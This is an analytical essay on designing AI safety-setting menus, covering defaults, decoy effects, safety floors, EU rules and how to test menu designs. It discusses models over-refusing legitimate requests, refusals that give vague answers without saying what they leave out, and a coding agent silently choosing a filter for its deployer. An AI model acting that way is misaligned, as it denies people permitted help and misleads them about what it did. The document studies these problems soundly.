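Factual mistakes are much easier to judge. Hausman's example is Gertrude in *Hamlet*, who drinks wine without knowing it is poisoned. A deployer who leaves the Gemini API's filters off, thinking they are on, has also made a mistake, whether or not they had a settled view about how cautious to be.

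### Harm to people who never saw the menu

A well-informed deployer can be satisfied with a setting that does more harm than good. Sunstein distinguishes nudges that reduce harm to others, such as making green energy the default, from nudges meant to help the person choosing. Many safety settings affect both the deployer and other people.

If the hypothetical product with 10,000 requests switches from Balanced to Open, it completes 1,485 more legitimate requests and assists with 15 more harmful ones. Suppose each harmful answer does as much damage as 300 completed legitimate requests do good. The 15 harmful answers then do as much damage as 4,500 completed requests do good, about three times the benefit of the switch.

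The deployer may get the full benefit but bear only a tenth of the damage, because the rest falls on strangers such as scam victims. It then gains 1,485 and loses 450, so Open is the right choice for the deployer even though it is wrong overall. A compromise effect that moved this deployer to Balanced would make the choice worse by the deployer's own standards but better when everyone's gains and losses are counted.

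An overly strict setting also affects people who did not choose it. Moving from Balanced to Strict stops 15 more harmful requests but leaves 1,485 more legitimate ones uncompleted. Those refused might include a worried parent asking a health service about a drug overdose. A deployer concerned mainly with its reputation could give the 15 harmful answers far more weight than the 1,485 refusals. Moving that deployer from Strict to Balanced could help its users even if the deployer preferred Strict.

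Surveys of deployers' satisfaction would miss both kinds of harm, as would the method that Farronato and colleagues used to value cookie banners.

### Steering and autonomy

Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, argue that governments and private institutions can legitimately steer people toward choices that benefit them, as long as people remain free to choose otherwise. They say that preferences are often ill-formed and that defaults, framing and starting points inevitably influence choices. On this view, a provider could turn on a filter by default and let deployers turn it off.

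Sunstein compares good nudges to a GPS device, which recommends a route but lets the driver choose the destination. A default filter would be similar for a deployer who has said their app is for children. When the provider knows nothing about the product, it is less clear what goal the default serves.

*Misconceptions about nudges* attributes to Waldron the objection that nudges undermine autonomy by treating people as mere objects for official control. The paper replies that nudges preserve freedom of choice, and that labels and warnings even help people choose better. This reply works well for a label stating how many harmful responses a filter level blocks, but it is weaker for a decoy, which leaves every option open without helping the deployer learn which one they need.

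An essay in Cato Unbound, an online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, disputes the claim that paternalism is inevitable. It argues that this framing itself exploits people's tendency to accept a description as given. It also warns that small steps can shift what seems like a reasonable middle. Banning smoking on airplanes was once the moderate position, but after some cities banned smoking almost everywhere, the airplane ban came to look permissive. This resembles a compromise effect in politics, and it could happen with AI settings in either direction. For example, a mode that lets an agent do almost anything may make a fairly permissive mode look cautious.

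Sunstein and Thaler are largely right that some default is usually unavoidable. If a developer's program calls the Gemini API without specifying a filter, Google has to decide what happens. It could reject the request and make the developer choose, but that would add work for everyone, including those who would have been happy with the default. Still, the need for a default does not justify any particular one. Nor does it excuse adding a decoy or an extreme level to influence choices, since a provider can leave these out.

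Safety floors remove options altogether, so they need a different defense, such as preventing harm to third parties. A developer has a strong claim to risk the files on their own computer, but a much weaker claim to put strangers at risk. The autonomy objection is therefore stronger against limits on a coding agent's permission modes, when the agent can reach only its user's own files, than against a floor that blocks help with weapons.

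## How should safety settings be designed and tested?

A provider should first decide what no setting will allow, then offer only levels that suit some real use, and choose the default based on the harm it is likely to cause or prevent. This advice rests on indirect evidence, because nobody seems to have tested it on a menu of AI safety settings, and each part of it has a drawback.

### Which levels to offer

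The safety floor should come first because it limits the damage from every later mistake. Even if a badly chosen default leads most deployers and their AI agents to the most permissive level, the floor still applies. It works best for requests that could severely harm strangers, such as those for help with weapons. The drawback is that customers cannot switch off its mistaken refusals. A biologist whose legitimate question resembles a request for a weapon is refused on every setting, so the provider should keep the floor narrow and publish how often it blocks legitimate requests.

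The provider should then remove any level that is worse than another on harmlessness, helpfulness and price. This removes accidental decoys and avoids the distrust that obvious decoys cause. It also prevents people from choosing the inferior option, as about a tenth of those without AI help apparently did in the British magazine experiment. The main drawback is that removing an old model can break products built on it. A provider could keep such a model available to existing customers and leave it off the menu for new ones.

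A provider should not add an extreme level only to move people toward the middle. It can check for this by asking whether it would still offer the level if doing so had no effect on the choice between the others. Strict passes this test if some deployers need it, such as the makers of children's apps. No range is neutral, though, because leaving Strict out puts Balanced at the end of the menu. A provider that follows this rule gives up an easy way to draw deployers away from Open, but it can pursue the same goal more transparently by making Balanced the default and explaining why.

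### How to describe the levels

The menu should show what share of harmful requests each level answers and what share of legitimate requests it refuses. For Balanced, these figures are 15% and 25%. If the menu shows only a label such as "Block some", the deployer has to guess both, and the compromise effect tends to be stronger when options have no numbers.

Numbers also make decoys more effective, which is a reason to remove inferior levels before publishing any scores. Chernev's experiments suggest that people will see a level with the same score on both measures as the natural compromise. Showing expected counts should reduce this risk, because a deployer who reads that Balanced will refuse 2,500 legitimate requests a week and answer 15 harmful ones is unlikely to think that the two figures balance.

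The main difficulty is measuring the rates, which depend on the test and may not match those in a deployer's own traffic. Small tests can also make a level look safer than it is. If a model answers none of 300 harmful test requests, the true rate at which it answers such requests could still be as high as about 1%. Providers should state the size of the test and let deployers repeat it on a sample of their own requests.

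### Defaults, questions and prompts

The default matters most for people who never open the menu. The provider can choose it by estimating how many legitimate requests the model would refuse at each level and how many harmful ones it would answer, then weighing both kinds of error by the harm they cause, including harm to people who don't use the product. To do this, the provider has to know what the product is for, so it could ask when the deployer registers and set the default accordingly.

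When users have different needs and know what they need, the provider can ask them to choose a setting, with nothing preselected. In the organ donation experiment, people who had to choose agreed to donate about as often as people who were donors by default, so a default of not donating would have poorly reflected what people wanted. Every safety level should also be equally easy to reach, because one extra click deterred most people who would otherwise have rejected cookies.

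Active choice takes time, and people who do not understand the question may answer at random. It also works poorly for software. If an API rejected requests that did not set a filter level, a coding agent might just pick one without telling the deployer.

Agents that act on a user's computer should rarely ask for approval, because frequent prompts cause approval fatigue, which makes them a weak protection. An automatic check can handle routine actions and leave the user to approve irreversible ones. No one would see the check's mistakes as they happen, but reviewing a random sample of the actions it allowed would reveal some of them.

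### A redesign for two deployers

Suppose a provider's menu lists Strict, Balanced and Open, with Balanced preselected and labeled "recommended". Two customers, a medical advice service and a fiction-writing service, each get 10,000 legitimate requests a week. The medical service also gets 40 harmful ones, such as requests for help faking a prescription, and the fiction service gets 200, mostly for stories that mock a real person.

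The table adds up the damage from harmful answers and refused legitimate requests. Each refused request counts as 1, and each harmful answer is assumed to count as 400 on the medical service and 20 on the fiction service.

| Weekly result | Strict | Balanced | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests refused, either service | 4,000 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Harmful requests answered, medical | 0 | 6 | 12 |
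| Total cost, medical | 4,000 | 4,900 | 5,800 |
| Harmful requests answered, fiction | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Total cost, fiction | 4,000 | 3,100 | 2,200 |

Strict is the best level for the medical service and Open is best for the fiction service, even though the fiction service gets five times as many harmful requests. Balanced, the recommended level, is best for neither because the steps between the variants are even, so anyone who gains by moving from Open to Balanced gains just as much by moving on to Strict. A compromise effect would therefore pull both deployers away from their best level.

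Real models probably do not trade one measure for the other so evenly. If Balanced refused 95% of harmful requests instead of 85%, its cost for the medical service would fall to 3,300, the lowest of the three settings.

The medical result could also change easily, because refusing a health question can do harm. If each refusal did more than 1.6 times as much harm as assumed, the best level would change from Strict to Open.

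Changing the options helps more than rearranging them. Suppose that 30 of the medical service's harmful requests and 1,000 of its legitimate ones are about prescriptions. The provider could apply Strict to that topic and Open to everything else. If each variant has the same error rates on every topic, this mixture refuses 1,300 legitimate requests and answers three harmful ones, for a total cost of 2,500. It makes fewer errors of both kinds than Balanced, so the medical service no longer needs to offer Balanced. Even if refusals cost twice as much as assumed, the mixture is still better than any single level. The mixture depends on software that can reliably recognize the topic.

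The medical service's new menu would default to the mixture, with Strict and Open as alternatives and the expected weekly counts beside each. The fiction service would start with Open. Because its writers have different needs, it could ask them once per project who the story is for, then apply Strict to stories for young children. The question is about readers because writers know their readers better than they know what a filter level does. Both services would have a safety floor.

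### Better ways to refuse

A provider can also reduce the harm of over-refusal by changing how its models decline requests. *Let Them Down Easy!* tested this with 480 Americans, who each rated eight prewritten chatbot answers. The researchers gave every request a harmless or harmful motive. For example, a participant might ask how to make fire without matches as a camper or as someone planning to burn evidence.

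Some answers complied fully, and others used one of four kinds of refusal. The table shows how each kind of refusal changed the average rating on a seven-point scale, compared with full compliance.

| Type of refusal | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with an explanation | −3.08 | −2.68 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
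| Redirection to a safer topic | −2.79 | −2.74 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | −1.42 | −1.41 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

Partial compliance gives general information without details that someone could act on. It reduced satisfaction by less than half as much as a direct refusal. If a partial answer kept half the value of a full one and gave no help to people with harmful aims, the medical service's loss under Strict would fall from 4,000 to 2,000 without any change to the menu.

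The study defines partial compliance as giving a deliberately vague or incomplete answer without stating that it is a refusal. Participants still rated it the most transparent of the four refusals, which suggests that many did not notice what was missing. On a medical service, someone asking about a drug interaction could mistake a vague answer for a complete one. A safer version, which the study did not test, would give the general information and state what it leaves out.

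In one study, participants preferred full answers even when their assigned motive was harmful, so a provider cannot judge whether a setting is safe by how satisfied users are. The study also covered only single exchanges, whereas a real user who gets a vague answer can ask again.

Providers would probably have to change how they train models to get more partial answers. The nine language models in the study seldom gave them. The researchers also tested six models as judges of answers, a role such models play in training, and these often rated partial answers lowest of the four types of refusal.

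### Letting users set the balance

People want different amounts of caution from the same model. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* used six models to generate 345,000 answers to requests for advice, some of which mentioned that the user was autistic. Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining social invitations 74% of the time when the user mentioned autism and 16% of the time when the user did not. Mentioning autism had much the same effect as a stricter safety setting, although the user had not asked for more caution.

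The researchers then interviewed 11 autistic adults, who disagreed about whether this caution was welcome. One was glad not to be pushed toward burnout. Another said of the cautious advice, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." Some people found caution helpful in one situation and patronizing in another, so even a level of caution they had chosen themselves might not suit every conversation.

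The study proposes a slider that lets users choose between comforting advice and encouragement to take opportunities. It would use activation steering, a technique that adjusts a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a behavior. Users could move the slider and regenerate the answer. The researchers did not build or test the slider, and they warn that it would burden people who may not know what kind of support they need.

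A slider would not remove menu effects, because its starting position is a default and its two ends define what looks moderate. It also suits only some decisions, such as whether to go to a party, which mainly affects the person asking. A slider that made a model more willing to help with fraud would put other people at risk.

The study also suggests showing users how often a model recommends each option, and why. Participants found this useful, but the explanations could also persuade them. One participant who had assumed that the model's reasoning was condescending changed their mind after reading its stated reasons. An explanation can make a default seem sensible even if the default doesn't suit the user.

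### Which legal rules apply

Several European Union rules cover defaults or manipulative design, but most were written for other problems. The closest are Article 25 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, Article 5 of the AI Act, and the secure-by-default duty in the *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024). The last column of the table is an interpretation, because courts have not yet settled how these rules apply to safety menus.

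| Rule | Applies from | Scope | Likely relevance to safety settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 25 | May 2018 | Personal data | Defaults for storing or sharing conversations |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | February 2024 | Interfaces of online platforms | Possibly the public parts of ChatGPT |
| AI Act, Article 5 | February 2025 | AI systems that use manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm | A chatbot that manipulates users into a dangerous choice |
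| Cyber Resilience Act, secure defaults | December 2027 | Security of hardware and software products | Default permission mode of an installed coding agent |

The GDPR's rule on defaults limits how much personal data a company collects, how long it keeps the data and who can see it. According to *Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default*, companies must not make personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people unless the person concerned intervenes. A chatbot that published conversations by default could break this rule. The rule does not require a filter for violent content.

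Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate people, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* shows that the ban applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that the GDPR or the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices already covers. That directive protects consumers, so the exclusion could exempt many menus in consumer products from the ban.

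It is unclear whether ChatGPT counts as a platform under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). The European Commission designated it a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, with extra duties from January 2027 (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). OpenAI will have to assess risks arising from the service's design, which might include its safety defaults. But being a search engine does not make ChatGPT a platform. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users configure and can share publicly, meet the definition of a platform, but that private prompts currently do not.

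The AI Act's ban applies to what an AI system does to people, so an ordinary settings page is probably outside it, even if its layout is misleading. A chatbot that deceived someone into turning off a protection would be closer to what the ban covers, if significant harm was likely.

The Cyber Resilience Act could matter more for coding agents. It requires manufacturers to sell products with a secure default configuration, unless they agree otherwise with a business customer for a tailor-made product. A cloud service counts as part of a product only if the manufacturer is responsible for it and the product can't work without it. The Act probably covers Claude Code, which runs on the user's computer and depends on Anthropic's models. It does not specify whether Manual or auto mode would be the secure default, so Anthropic would have to base its choice on a risk assessment.

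This duty starts on December 11, 2027, and covers products sold before then only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them afterward. The Act's reporting duties took effect on September 11, 2026 (Slaughter and May, 2026).

The Commission proposed a further law, the Digital Fairness Act, on November 11, 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) reports that the act would ban dark patterns, design tricks that push people into decisions they might not otherwise make. Fines could reach 6% of a company's global turnover. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the act would replace the directive on unfair commercial practices, but Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions.

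The proposal covers dealings between businesses and consumers, so it would not protect a deployer that buys access to an API. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open how well the proposal would protect consumers who use AI agents. Neither the proposal nor the four existing rules clearly require a provider to turn on content filters for its business customers.

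### A test that a provider could run

A provider could measure all three menu effects by randomly assigning new customers to one of five menus. Patchy is the decoy that Balanced beats on both measures.

| Menu | Options | Preselected option |
|---|---|---|
| A | Balanced, Open | None |
| B | Strict, Balanced, Open | None |
| C | Balanced, Patchy, Open | None |
| D | Strict, Balanced, Open | Strict |
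| E | Strict, Balanced, Open | Open |

A compromise effect would appear as a difference between A and B, and a decoy effect as a difference between A and C. The difference between D and E measures the default effect, and B shows what people choose from the same options without a default.

In an experiment, the safety level a customer selects should control their actual product, so that the choice has real consequences. Deployers and individual users need separate experiments because the drawbacks of each setting differ between the two groups. The provider should also record whether a person or an AI agent made each choice. Language models that imitate customers should not replace real customers in these experiments, because they can respond to a menu differently from the people they imitate.

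Randomly giving some deployers a permissive default could expose strangers to harm, so no menu should offer a setting below the safety floor. The provider should also decide in advance how much harm would lead it to stop the experiment.

An eight-week test would give customers time to notice refusals and change their settings. The provider should record each customer's first choice, any later changes and any cancellation. It should then compare the full groups assigned to each menu, including people who never opened it or who left. If a strict default drove away the customers who disliked it, counting only those who stayed would make it look more popular than it was.

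To test whether a menu made a product safer, the provider could run the same harmful and legitimate requests through each deployer's final configuration, including its system prompt. The share of deployers choosing each setting does not show this on its own. People should check the test results, since Al Hasan and Biswas's AI judges often disagreed about which answers were harmful. Human reviewers could also rate a random sample of real conversations, with suitable privacy protections.

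Average harmful compliance and over-refusal may change much less than the share of deployers choosing each setting. If a menu moves 10% of deployers from Open to Balanced, harmful compliance falls by only 1.5 percentage points and over-refusal rises by the same amount. The provider should report these averages both per deployer and per user, because one large deployer can have more users than hundreds of small ones combined.

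At the end, the provider could show deployers the results for their own traffic and ask them to choose again with nothing preselected. If deployers who had seen one menu switched more often than the others, that menu had probably led more of them to choose a level that did not suit them.

### How many participants the test needs

The number of people needed in each group depends mainly on the smallest effect that the provider wants to detect. For a comparison of two shares, p₁ and p₂, an approximate formula is:

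n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of finding a difference between the menus if there is none. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of the chosen size if it exists.

Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% requires about 385 people per group, calculated as 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) ÷ 0.01. The table gives the group sizes for smaller effects.

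| Rise in an option's share | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 40% to 50% | About 385 |
| 40% to 45% | About 1,530 |
| 40% to 43% | About 4,200 |

A test of five menus would therefore need about 1,900 deployers to detect a ten-point change and about 21,000 to detect a three-point change. Many providers could recruit enough users for the larger test, but few are likely to have enough new deployers.

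Several features of the test increase the number of people needed. The compromise comparison counts only people who choose Balanced or Open, so if 20% of the menu B group choose Strict, that group needs about 480 people instead of 385. Testing three effects also gives three chances of a false positive. Dividing the 5% significance level among the three tests keeps the overall risk at about 5%, but raises the basic requirement from 385 people to about 515.

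Users from the same company may also make similar choices, so each user adds less information. If the provider assigns whole companies to menus, with 20 users per company and a correlation of 0.05 between colleagues' choices, the required sample rises from 385 to about 750 users.

A test with 385 deployers per group could easily miss a three-percentage-point effect. For a provider with 100,000 deployers, an effect of that size would put 3,000 products on a different safety level. The provider should therefore publish the range of effects consistent with its data, even if it finds no significant difference.
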